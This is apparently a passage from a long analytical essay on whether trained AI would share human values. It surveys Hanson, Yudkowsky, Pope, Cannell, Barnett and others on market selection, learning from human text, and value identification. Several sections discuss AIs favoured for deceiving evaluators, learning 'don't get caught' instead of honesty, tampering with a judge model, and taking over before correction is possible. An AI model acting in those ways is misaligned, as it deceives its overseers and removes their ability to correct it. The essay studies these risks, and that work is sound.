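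A critic of the 2012 comment replied that someone could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child", but nobody would treat it like one. The critic wanted a specific argument that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Hanson defended the word "descendant" in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He defined a thing's descendants broadly, as the similar future things it causes, if they tend to cause similar things in turn. He accepted that this includes pebbles knocked along by a kicked pebble, computer viruses, and novels that lead other authors to write similar ones. Most of these are poor descendants because they inherit few of our features or soon stop reproducing. He thought advanced AIs would inherit much more. Under such a wide definition, calling an AI a descendant is no evidence about its goals, so the argument has to rest on which features it inherits.

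Hanson also reported that people who fear unaligned AIs more than unaligned humans couldn't explain much about why. Yudkowsky's argument from genetics offers an explanation, since even a child raised in the strangest culture has nearly all the mental equipment that people share. In an exchange that Lantz renders in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Grace similarly suggests that human biology may keep human values within limits. Hanson answers that anthropology shows those values can vary extremely. They do vary greatly, but every culture that anthropologists have studied consisted of people with human brains.

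### Selection by buyers

A third version of the objection relies on market pressure and doesn't require AIs to inherit anything from the human mind. Devices that harm their users don't sell, so decades of sales should favour ones that treat people well. Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying that the best way to make AIs successful products is to make them act as if they have our values.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that nearly all industrial AI development is in effect natural selection, because firms select AIs for competitiveness. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. In reply, Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AIs to domestication, because intelligent people with foresight do the selecting and can select for docility and obedience.

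A reader of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) quotes a passage in which Boudry uses dogs as an example. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, which is all that natural selection requires, yet most breeds are friendly. An owner whose dog attacks someone will usually have it put down or at least stop it from breeding. Boudry argues that AIs are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

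How far such selection can go depends on how faithfully designs pass on their traits. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory that separates the two effects:

change in the average of z = Cov(f ÷ f̄, z) + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ).

Here zₙ is the value of a trait in design n, f measures how many successors each design gets, and f̄ is the average of f. The first term, a covariance, is positive when designs with more of the trait get more successors. In the second term, sₙ is the share of design n after selection, and z′ₙ is the average value of the trait among its successors. That term is negative when copying reduces the trait.

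Suppose that half of all AI designs are benign, and that buyers' preferences give each benign design twice as many successors as each of the others. If successors always match their parents, the benign share rises from one half to two thirds in one generation. Now suppose that only half the successors of benign designs are benign, and that other designs never have benign successors. The share then falls to one third, although buyers prefer benign designs just as strongly. If 90% of the successors of benign designs are benign, the share eventually settles at 80%. If half or fewer are, it shrinks towards zero.

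Dogs pass on their traits reliably because most of a puppy's DNA is an exact copy of its parents'. The wholesale redesigns that Boudry and Friederich describe would not guarantee that traits carry over. Engineers could preserve a good trait on purpose, but they would have to know which part of the design produces it.

Buyers can also select only for what they can observe. Cigarettes have sold well for over a century even though they harm their users, because the harm comes decades after the purchase. Harris proves that, in his model, if an AI's success depends on its real usefulness plus its ability to deceive human evaluators, selection will favour both. He suggests that objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, might reduce this danger. Such a task would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but it measures competence, and a competent AI can still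 have bad goals.

Hendrycks adds that people may accept AIs that are harder to understand because those AIs perform better, which reduces human oversight. Markets also can't correct a failure unless they survive it. A firm can recall a faulty car after a few crashes, but it can't recall an AI whose first serious failure leaves nobody able to do so.

Despite these limits, market selection should remove many open and repeated harms while AIs are weak enough for people to switch off. But the objection holds only if an AI that behaves well under those conditions will also behave well when people can no longer correct it.

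### Leaving the starting region

An AI that improves itself might not stay near the designs people started from. In his list of positions, Yudkowsky expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that starts to change itself haphazardly. The changes would make it more capable overall but might alter its values. It would then become intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, permanently fixing them in whatever form they had reached.

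Harris likewise assumes that an advanced AI may design successors that have little in common with it, even after one generation. In his model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get but don't control which successors an AI proposes. He also shows that successors need not become fitter without further assumptions. One sufficient set of assumptions includes a minimum chance that any AI will start a line of descendants just like itself. His model leaves out the possibility that AIs communicate with each other or adjust their design strategy to what people do.

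Hanson expects more continuity. In the Quillette essay he predicts that AIs will tend to pass their own features on to the AIs they help build. In his 2025 essay he questions whether all human influence must come early, since people might have a long period in which to react to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like. Yudkowsky's story requires self-improvement to be too fast or too hard to follow for people to do this. Boudry and Friederich accept that there would be a similar danger if AIs "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing among themselves.

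### Which features, and by what path

Descent from human designs would make friendly AI likely only if some process copied human values into the AI. An accurate copy of a human brain would include its owner's values, because the brain holds them. *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk*, a critical account of Hanson's views, grants that a digital human might deal very well with the problem, but says that current AIs and their training are far from that.

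Reused parts, such as a planning method or a memory system, are a less promising way to pass on human values because they can serve almost any goal. Designers could write a value in directly, but they would need the same knowledge that the small-target argument holds to be necessary. Buyers can reward an AI for considerate behaviour whatever its motives.

In 2023, Hanson listed the features he had in mind, including laughter, love, friendship, music, markets, law and liberty. He wrote that we are giving these to AIs because we want them to share our world. That gives a motive for copying them but doesn't explain how the copying works. Some of these features needn't be values, since an AI could trade in markets and obey laws only because doing so was useful.

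Even if an AI copied a human value exactly, that value might not protect people. Parents are devoted mainly to their own children, so an AI that inherited this devotion might direct it at the AIs it builds. Hanson himself says that evolved things tend to be wary of coexisting rivals and indulgent towards their descendants, but neither habit protects ancestors. In *AI is Acceleration*, he expects AIs to inherit many of our features, then to "change their priorities, and win conflicts with human ancestors", as he thinks human descendants have usually done.

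## The objection that AI trained on human culture inherits it

An AI could pick up the features Hanson listed, such as friendship and law, from human writing. A language model starts with random weights and gets nearly all its abilities from text that people wrote. If a mind's character depends on what it learns rather than what it is made of, a network trained on human text could resemble human minds even though its hardware is nothing like a brain.

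If this objection is right, capability and friendliness are not independent in the search formula. Builders train a system on human text to make it capable, and that text is also full of human values. They would therefore be searching a part of mind design space where human values are common, however rare they are elsewhere.

### The brain as a general learner

Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for computing power, held a version of this view before language models succeeded. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he argued that evolution gave the brain a learning method, a rough layout and a system of rewards, and that people learn most of the rest. He opposed the "evolved modularity" theory of the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, which describes the mind as a collection of specialised parts that evolved to solve particular problems.

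If the specialised parts make a mind human, an AI without them will be alien no matter what text it learns from. If people instead acquire most of their minds through general learning, an AI that is also a general learner and has similar experience should acquire much of the same.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) traced Yudkowsky's pessimism to a set of assumptions that Cannell rejected. These included the beliefs that the brain is inefficient hardware running badly organised software and that human minds are a narrow and complicated target. Cannell wrote that training a network on the internet means training it on human thoughts, and so partly distilling human minds. He also claimed to have predicted well in advance that language models would share many human biases and limitations.

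Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) gives some evidence for general learning. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind most language models, specifically for language, but with almost no changes it can also learn to recognise images, process audio and play games. Similarly, when someone loses a sense, the brain puts the regions that served it to other uses.

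This is good evidence that one learning system can acquire many different abilities, depending on its data. It is weaker evidence about values, because a person whose brain region takes on a new function still feels hunger, pain and affection. The experiment doesn't remove these innate drives.

### Drives that reading doesn't supply

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it implies about AI safety, focused on innate drives in his reply to Cannell, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). Byrnes agrees with Cannell that much of the brain learns from scratch, but he argues that people also have innate drives that don't come from their culture, and that these drives influence what they take from it.

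A taste for ice cream shows how the two work together. Our distant ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution can't have given us a taste for it directly. As Pope explains, evolution gave people circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. Eating ice cream activates these circuits, which makes a person more inclined to eat it again. A language model can learn from a million descriptions of ice cream that people love it, but reading them doesn't give it the circuits.

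The same applies to moral education. A commenter under Pope's post compared dogs with cats. The commenter once told a dog to do something, not knowing that its absent owner had forbidden it. The dog was miserable, although nobody was there to punish it. The commenter's cat learned which behaviour brought punishment but kept stealing unguarded food. These are one person's impressions of a few pets, but they illustrate how the same treatment can teach one animal that something is wrong and another only to avoid doing it while watched, depending on what each was like beforehand. The commenter expected AI to be more like dogs and children, because it develops in close contact with many people.

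Another commenter put the objection in terms of upbringing, and argued that raising a human baby in a good household produces a good person because a child is born ready to respond to kindness. There is no reason to expect the same from a computer program. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument years earlier in *The Detached Lever Fallacy*, which a participant in the thread summarised. According to that summary, people can adopt a wide range of values and have an inborn strategy for choosing among them based on how others treat them. An AI has no such strategy unless its training or designers provide one.

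Pope agreed in reply that the genome influences people's values through their reward circuits, but pointed out that AI developers have much more control than evolution did. Evolution could adjust the circuits only from one generation to the next, and it couldn't control what each person experienced. Developers choose the training data and which actions to reward, so they can use rewards to supply the drives if human text doesn't.

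That may well work, but it changes the objection, because the AI now gets its motives from people who have to know what to reward rather than inheriting them from culture. Pope conceded that developers often use a learned reward system whose exact workings they don't know. Developers need much less knowledge than someone writing out human values by hand, because the network already has concepts such as honesty and harm, but they still have to direct the training at the right concepts.

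### The sphere and the threads

In 2023, Yudkowsky presented his earlier view of minds to a much larger audience on the Bankless podcast. He described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. He compared people to cars of the same make and model, with the same brand of engine, painted slightly different colours.

Pope called this picture "extremely misleading". His argument begins with the fact that real data with many dimensions generally vary in only a few main ways. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but photographs of one face differ mainly in a few ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. Almost all other points in the space look like static. Mathematicians say that data like these face photographs lie on a manifold (roughly, a curved surface) with a low intrinsic dimension, which is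 the number of ways a point can vary while staying on the surface. Pope compared real data to a sparse hairball, with thin, tangled strands and vast gaps between them.

Pope thought the powerful minds that people could build in the near future form a set like this, because very few learning methods work well enough to produce one. Brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researchers who arrived at this combination were mostly trying to build something good at language rather than copy the brain, so Pope took the resemblance as a sign that there are few ways to succeed.

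The available data are also limited, because developers need enormous amounts of text and most of it comes from people, particularly through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope concluded that near-future minds would fill far less of the space than the sphere suggests and would be more like humans than one would expect. He thought they would differ more because of their data than because of their design. Since human lives vary a great deal, he even expected human minds to be spread widely among the AI ones.

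Part of Pope's argument doesn't depend on human text, but that part doesn't show that AI minds would be close to ours. A set can be tiny without its members being close together. If 100 metres of thread, a tenth of a millimetre thick, were strung around a room measuring 5 by 4 by 2.5 metres, it would take up about one part in 64 million of the room, yet two points on it could be almost seven metres apart. Minds confined to thin strands could likewise be very different from us. The expectation that they will be close to us has to come from the claims about shared learning methods and shared data.

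The convergence of brains and language models gives some support to the claim about methods, but it is a single case. It also concerns how minds learn, and two people who learn the same way can want very different things. The claim about data is more important because it gives a reason to expect the part of design space that developers explore to be close to human minds in particular.

### How alike are separately trained networks?

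Pope cited two experimental results as evidence that similar training produces similar minds. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* reports that researchers can join parts of separately trained networks into one that works without further training, if the original networks have similar designs and data. This would be impossible if each network encoded its inputs in a way the others couldn't use.

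The result is evidence that networks represent things in similar ways, but that doesn't mean they have similar motives. A burglar and a police officer can have the same mental map of a town and want different things. To compare motives, researchers would have to find situations in which different motives lead to different choices, and joining networks that do the same task doesn't do this.

The other paper, *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True*, describes an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters that researchers trained by adjusting only 40. Pope inferred that the networks this method could produce form a set with an intrinsic dimension of at most 40. Ordinary training is much less restrictive, but he expected the networks it produces to form a set with far fewer dimensions than the whole space.

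One commenter found the number 40 hard to believe, because 40 randomly picked parameters at about three bits each would contribute only 120 bits, which seemed too little for such a complicated task. The commenter guessed that most of the effort had gone into choosing which 40 directions to allow, then checked the paper and confirmed that the researchers had put effort into this choice. In the extreme case, a single parameter is enough if the only path it can follow is the one ordinary training has already taken.

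The criticism is right about the amount of information involved. Each direction in a space of 30 million dimensions takes about 30 million numbers to describe, so the 40 adjustable numbers are a tiny part of what determines the finished network. The experiment shows that training can succeed inside a cleverly chosen small region, but not that different developers would end up in the same region.

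### Forty dimensions are still a lot

Another commenter accepted Pope's account of manifolds but thought it was compatible with Yudkowsky's. The comparison with painted cars already implies that human minds vary in only a few ways. The commenter wrote that it would basically match Yudkowsky's picture if the space of minds had, say, 40 intrinsic dimensions, and humans were all the same on 37 of them and varied on the other three.

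If each of the 40 dimensions has ten possible settings, there are 10^40 possible minds, and humans occupy 1,000 of them, or one in 10^37. Even with 40 dimensions instead of 30 million, the human share is extremely small.

Pope replied that the data matter more than the design, so training on human data can bring a network surprisingly close to human minds on the dimensions that concern values and behaviour. In the example, suppose human text fixes 35 of the 37 shared dimensions at their human settings and leaves the other two free. Training can then produce 10^5 different AIs, of which 1,000 match humans on all 37 dimensions. That is one in 100, up from one in 10^37. But the result may still be bad if one of the two free dimensions is whether the AI cares about people.

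The main disagreement in this exchange is over which features of an AI its training data determine. A third commenter similarly argued that the set of likely minds could be vastly larger than "basically human", and that the values of those minds matter, not their architecture. Pope answered that he had meant to include values, and that training an AI to imitate people would make it more like them. He also noted that his drawing of the space showed some groups of AIs far from any human.

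Yudkowsky took little part in this discussion. He called the post rather long, asked for its strongest point, and questioned why Pope had responded to a simplified podcast presentation instead of Yudkowsky's detailed arguments. Pope suggested his criticism of Yudkowsky's remark about self-improvement, and said he most wanted an answer on comparisons between evolution and AI training. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misunderstood the remark, which meant only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. He didn't discuss the sphere, although one reader thought the passage about manifolds was the best part of the post.

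### Knowing, behaving and wanting

An AI could inherit human values in at least three senses: it might know what people value, behave as people with those values do, or want what they want. A language model that has read about ice cream knows that people like it and can write an enthusiastic review, but neither shows whether the model wants anything like ice cream.

Human text is an excellent source of knowledge about values. It contains laws, quarrels, apologies and advice, and a network can't predict such writing well without learning a lot about what people approve of. Whether that knowledge makes a friendly AI easier to build is a separate question. Human-like behaviour is also easy to observe, since a model that predicts human text can also generate similar text.

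It is harder to show that an AI trained on human culture would inherit human motives than that it would inherit human behaviour. In a written debate with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky doubted that training would teach an AI "don't steal" rather than "don't get caught". An honest person and a frightened thief behave identically in a shop full of cameras. When two rules agree on every training example, adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change the odds of the AI learning one rather than the other. A model can learn that both motives exist from the confessions and descriptions of conscience in human writing, but that doesn't mean it will acquire the better one.

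A commenter on Pope's post thought Yudkowsky had no good argument for his pessimism on this point. To the commenter, Yudkowsky seemed to reason that because human motives came from a particular evolved brain, nothing very different from that brain could have them. The commenter objected that the same reasoning could once have been used to conclude that only something very like a bird could fly. Another commenter replied that the correct comparison is with flying *as birds do*, which aeroplanes don't. Both points are fair. Flight is a single result that different machines can achieve in different ways, but nobody knows whether human-like concern for others is as easy to reach by another route.

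Prediction by itself doesn't require a network to resemble any of the people it predicts. Suppose 90% of the people who write about finding a wallet return it and 10% keep it. A good predictor gives "returned it" a probability of about 90% if it has no other information about the writer. If earlier paragraphs reveal that the writer is a habitual thief, it must rate "kept it" as more likely. A network that always predicted honesty would be a worse predictor, so training rewards the ability to predict many kinds of people, honest and dishonest.

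Cannell could reply that the best way to predict what people write is to reproduce the thinking behind it. This is plausible for some texts, but a commenter on his post pointed out that a model can mimic human errors without the kind of cognition that produced them, and that only some of the text on the internet has human thoughts behind it. Even when a network reproduces someone's reasoning, it may use that reasoning only to make predictions, as a detective can work out what a murderer will do next without wanting to kill.

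The same reasoning counts against some pessimistic predictions. On the podcast, Yudkowsky guessed that a model trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that count as human but are easier to predict, though he called this a "very unreliable wild guess". Pope answered that these models predict text without having prediction as a goal, just as water flows downhill without looking for ways to get lower. He reported that when models are told in a prompt that they can influence their future training data, they choose texts that suit whatever role the prompt gives them, rather than simply the most predictable texts.

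This observation is evidence against Yudkowsky's guess. It also counts against the view that models inherit human motives, because a preference that changes with the prompt looks more like part of a role than a lasting value. Developers train models further to play one role consistently, but the result then depends on that training as well as on human culture.

### Where the examples run out

Human-like behaviour could be enough for many purposes, whatever produces it. Yudkowsky came close to granting this on Bankless, where he said he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with "our basic notions of morality". His example of a difficult task was making a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cellular level, without destroying the world as a side effect.

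One commenter argued that an AI can copy ordinary moral behaviour fairly easily, but that this doesn't help much once people want it to make large changes or take over specialised work. Much of medical ethics, for example, deals with the problems of being both a doctor and a human being. Some of its rules may not suit an AI doctor, and nobody has written rules that would.

Pope thought it was a mistake to ask for a method that could give an AI any goal. Developers can most easily train behaviour they have many examples of, and they have many of people acting on human values but none of anyone duplicating a strawberry. He would train an AI on broader aims, such as following instructions, doing research and avoiding disruption, then have it work on duplicating the strawberry in many steps under human supervision. The plan is sensible as long as people can judge the steps.

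In the same thread, a commenter doubted that methods for making a chatbot polite would stop an AI that designs proteins from accidentally killing patients. Pope answered that developers could train the AI's biological work directly with human feedback. If they trained only its language, he argued, the result would depend on how well the AI connected words with molecules. The restraints on its language would carry over to its designs if it could accurately describe those designs to itself in words. Without that ability, the restraints wouldn't carry over, but the AI also couldn't use its skill with language to plan its designs.

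Pope's second case assumes that planning in words is the only good way to design proteins. An AI might instead become very good at biology by learning from molecular data and laboratory results, with little help from human writing. The human culture it inherited would then have little influence on its work in biology.

### Being nearly human

Some readers of Pope's post weren't reassured by the idea that AI would resemble humans. One imagined that, of every 100 minds drawn at random, 99 would kill us and one would let us thrive. In the same scenario, of every 100 minds trained on human data, 90 would let us thrive, nine would kill us and one would torture us. The commenter wasn't sure which kind was preferable, since a paperclip maximiser would have no interest in torturing us.

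The percentages are invented, and anyone whose main concern is survival would choose a mind trained on human data. But the example is a good reason not to treat distance from human minds as a measure of danger. Human text contains cruelty and revenge as well as kindness, and an AI that resembles people might resemble cruel or vengeful ones. Another reader worried even about an AI that resembles decent people, because humans behave worse in extreme circumstances, and an AI that makes every important decision would always be in them.

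Even an AI with an ordinary person's motives would be in an unusual position. A commenter on Cannell's post wrote that anyone who could send their mind over the internet and copy it almost effortlessly would think very differently. Human customs about promises, punishment and death developed among people who can't do either.

The objection also depends on human data continuing to shape the most capable systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games. Pope thought this was possible because Go has a simple goal that a computer can score exactly, so the program could learn from as many games against itself as it needed. Nobody can generate a million scientific discoveries and score them in the same way, so he expected developers to keep relying on human examples for open-ended work. If developers find other ways to score that work, AIs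 could learn to do it with less human data.

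## Whether a model that knows human values makes the target easier to hit

A language model learns a great deal from human text about what people value, even if it never has the same goals. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this knowledge should have made the writers around MIRI more hopeful. He claimed that they had expected it to be hard to put human values into a form a machine could use. But GPT-4, the leading model at the time, could already judge outcomes much as people do.

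Yudkowsky disagreed, as did his colleagues Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, and Rob Bensinger, who worked on its public writing. They replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty had always been making an AI care about those values.

### Barnett's evidence

Someone may fail to do what you intended because your instructions leave out part of what you want, or because they don't want to follow your instructions. Barnett thought that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard for AI, and that GPT-4 showed the first was easier than expected. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what he meant rather than what he literally typed.

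Barnett was writing about "value identification", which an entry on Arbital, an online reference work, defined as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". He took this to require something that people could ask about any outcome and that would answer about as well as an ordinary person. He thought GPT-4 was on the way to meeting that standard, though he didn't claim that it cared about the answers. He said several times that he was not claiming MIRI expected AIs to be ignorant of human values. An AI could understand our values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent.

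His best evidence is a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about". Later he divided the critical work into designing a process that learns values and correctly connecting its result to the part of the AI that chooses actions.

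Barnett found the same concern elsewhere. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a talk that year, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect AI alignment (giving AIs the goals people intend) to be hard, and answered with a fable about programmers who specify the wrong goal.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need ball bearings, but improving them is no reason to expect that anyone will build it.

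Yudkowsky also admitted that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, so they had not worded their older explanations to prevent this misreading. Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

Soares pointed to the abstract of his 2016 paper, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He said he had often begun with the fragility of human values because most audiences needed to hear that first. He thought choosing something worth aiming for was less than a fifth of the problem.

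Bensinger explained that filling the cauldron was a toy problem in the theory of agents. Nobody could write down a simple formal description of an AI that would reliably do it without major side effects, even though the task sounds easy. MIRI had hoped the puzzle would bother some mathematician enough to solve it. He did not think MIRI had ever considered Barnett's queryable function an important part of the alignment problem.

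### What the older texts support

Bensinger had published an essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", in 2013, a decade before this dispute. He was answering people who thought friendliness would be easy. They reasoned that an AI too stupid to understand "Be Friendly" would be too stupid to harm us, and that a smarter one could follow the instruction. He replied that a superintelligence would understand the instruction but would act on it only if its programmers had built it to care about what they meant.

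This reply from Yudkowsky and his colleagues predates language models such as GPT-4. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion from before those models, a commenter wrote that Yudkowsky expected an AI with the goal of making humans happy to put everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI would know that its programmers hadn't wanted this, but it "just won't care". MIRI's 2017 technical agenda made a similar point by comparing AI to people, who understand why natural selection made sex pleasurable but use contraceptives anyway.

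However, Bensinger's essay also supports Barnett. Bensinger wrote that programmers must specify the seed AI before there is a superintelligence to help them. He thought making the seed fully understand "Be Friendly!" seemed "at least as difficult as just programming Friendliness into it". Unless people solved the problem themselves, he wrote, they couldn't "pinpoint Friendliness in advance, out of the space of utility functions".

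Builders can consult GPT-4 about human values while they are still deciding what to build, but a superintelligence that understands those values is no help if it takes over before anyone can use its understanding. This difference in timing matters even if MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand us. Barnett guessed that MIRI's writers had expected machines to master language only just before general AI arrived, too late to help with alignment. He cited Yudkowsky's 2010 approval of a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted GPT-4's level of language ability so early, and called it "an update to some of our models of AI".

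Some of Barnett's other evidence is weaker. He quoted an Arbital entry that describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". The entry suggests that such a function would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence. GPT-4 falls far short of that ideal, since it judges short descriptions about as well as a person does. Bensinger also noted that the entry defining value identification was only three sentences long. He couldn't tell from it whether "pinpointing" outcomes to an agent meant putting them in its beliefs or in its goals.

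Yudkowsky's May 2024 note on his burning-house essay fairly describes what he argued there. He had called a genie safe only if it "shares all your judgment criteria", which is a requirement about what the genie wants. But the note can't settle the dispute, because Barnett relied mainly on texts from 2016 and 2017.

Those texts describe two difficulties, so "always in every instance" is too strong. In 2004 Yudkowsky ranked choosing something nice for an AI to do as harder than keeping its goal fixed. But showing that one difficulty has shrunk doesn't refute the argument about the other. A year later, Barnett stood by his claim but regretted his careless wording. He restated the claim in terms of behaviour, saying that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually follow the intention behind an instruction.

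### Writing values out and pointing to them

The two sides were partly discussing different quantities. Let V be a description of human values that an AI could act on, and let K(V) be its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Let M be a trained model, and let K(V | M) be the length of the shortest program that produces V when it can consult M. Apart from a small correction,

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M).

If M already represents human values, K(V | M) may be tiny even though K(V) is unchanged. The model contains the complexity, so its builders have to supply only enough information to locate those values within it.

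Suppose a model contains a million concepts, one of which is exactly the right account of what is good for people. Picking it out takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If writing out human values from scratch took a billion bits, developers would now have to supply only about 20. They would also have to train the model, but they do that anyway to make it capable.

According to one reader's summary of Barnett's position, human values had been a small target, but a short piece of code could now call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett called this summary reasonably accurate. The instruction "Ask the model how good this outcome is." has 39 characters, or only 312 bits at eight bits per character.

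Yudkowsky later wrote that even a perfect device for evaluating outcomes would not change the complexity of what has to go inside the AI. He was right about K(V), the subject of his essay on wishes, but Barnett was also right that the device would greatly reduce what the builders have to specify.

Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is a short instruction too. Nobody thinks phoning a stranger solves the alignment problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while a language model could be built into the AI and examine each plan. But a short instruction is useful only if it directs the AI to a source of good judgment and the AI acts on that judgment.

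A better model may also fail to help if training, rather than a programmer, picks the goal. A commenter noted that a better model makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so the difference in bits between goals matters more than the number of bits each one takes. Suppose that each extra bit halves the chance that training picks a goal. If human values take 1,000 bits to specify and "whatever people approve of" takes 995, training is 32 times as likely to pick approval. If a better model reduces these to 20 and 15 bits, approval is still 32 times as likely. The odds would improve only if the gap narrowed, and GPT-4's good answers are poor evidence of that because both goals would usually lead to the same answers.

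### The wrong concept

The example of a million concepts assumed that one was exactly right and that the builders could recognise it. Suppose instead that 64 of the concepts give the same answers to every question the builders think to ask. These might include "good for people", "what people call good" and "what looks good when people check". The builders can then narrow the million concepts to 64, which supplies about 14 of the 20 bits, but their questions can't supply the last six.

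Those six bits may not matter while the AI gives advice about familiar situations, but they matter a great deal if it searches among unfamiliar options, where a nearly correct goal can lead it to a very bad plan. Soares recalled Yudkowsky describing an AI trying to determine whether its task is to do what people value or what they rate highly. The AI builds something that only looks good, people rate it highly, and it concludes that its task is the second, so in this case more human feedback makes it more confident in the wrong concept.

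Soares therefore thought it wasn't enough for an AI to answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person. The hard part was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and he didn't think ordinary people could do that directly either. He did think sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing an AI at the results of their own further reflection. Pointing it at a model of human reflection would probably work significantly worse, because subtle flaws in the model would lead to large differences in the result.

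Barnett asked for a prediction about what people could do in this area that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. The prediction is definite, but Soares admitted that it tests the relevant ability only tangentially. A model could know that people don't want to die even if it couldn't invent a new idea in moral philosophy.

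Barnett also thought it unreasonable to demand judgment better than a human's. In the essay on wishes, Yudkowsky had described the task as capturing the judgments "you would make". In a later text on the difficulty of alignment, he said he wasn't asking for perfect goals, only for an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone. Barnett's argument is a good answer to anyone who requires the best possible future, but it is less convincing about survival under strong optimization. He conceded that a human-level account of our values might have strange flaws if an AI pushed it to extremes. He also expected builders to need better ways of supervising very capable AIs.

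### Getting the concept into the goal

Even if builders find the right concept, they still have to make it the AI's goal. Yudkowsky wrote that "nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything". Developers can change how a model behaves, but no known method lets them select one of its internal concepts and ensure that a very capable AI will pursue only that concept.

Barnett's proposal was roughly to use one model as a judge. Developers would ask it how good various outcomes are, then train a second AI to bring about outcomes that get high scores. A commenter pointed out that the second AI could learn at least three different goals:

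- to get high scores by any means, including tampering with the judge;
- to do what the judge would score highly if nobody had tampered with it;
- to do what is actually good for people.

All three goals earn the same reward as long as the judge makes no mistakes and the AI can't tamper with it. The 20 bits pick out a concept in the judge, but training may not copy that concept into the second AI. Barnett gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working. But the plan under discussion assumed that this problem had been solved, and he agreed that it hadn't been.

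Builders could avoid the copying step by writing a program that searches for the plan the judge scores highest. The judge's concept would then be the program's goal by construction, just as a chess program's goal is whatever its score measures. But this design is also the most likely to find plans that the judge scores highly by mistake. If 64 concepts were still possible, the builders would be relying completely on the six bits needed to choose among them, which they had been unable to check.

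Some readers thought MIRI was too confident in separating prediction from preference. One asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Nobody had good enough evidence about its internal workings to settle the matter. Another reader, who broadly agreed with MIRI, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences, but asked whether much more powerful ones would do so robustly. This reader would have become more hopeful if developers could make models that resist attempts to talk them out of their rules, without extra filters on their inputs and outputs. Testing for that resistance is better than asking a model ethical questions, because it measures whether the model's behaviour survives pressure. But it is still a test of behaviour, and an AI with any of the three goals might pass it.

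### The dispute since 2025

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward, much as natural selection gave people many separate wants. On this account, it makes little difference that the AI knows what its developers wanted.

Bensinger defended the book in a reply to a review by the philosopher Will MacAskill. Max Harms, who also writes on AI alignment, broadly liked the review but disagreed with its overall conclusion. He agreed with MacAskill that the comparison with evolution is informative in some ways but limited, and thought the most basic difference was that evolution "wasn't trying". Barnett has continued to argue the other side, including in an essay he co-wrote in November 2025.

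Barnett's point about timing also applies to the comparison with evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness when evolution shaped their drives, so evolution could not have made that concept their goal. A language model learns about human welfare from text before developers train it to behave as an assistant, so that training can build on a concept the model already has. This makes it more plausible that training could give an AI the right goal, but it doesn't show that the goal will be human welfare rather than a related concept, such as human approval.

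## How the argument was restated for trained language models

Developers train a network until it behaves well enough, and it ends up with whatever goals the training happened to produce. Anyone who still thinks friendly AI is a small target therefore has to say what training selects from, and why so few of the options would be good for people. Since 2022, writers on both sides have talked less about possible minds and more about possible plans, the motives that would fit the same training, and the characters a single model can play.

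### Plans that would succeed

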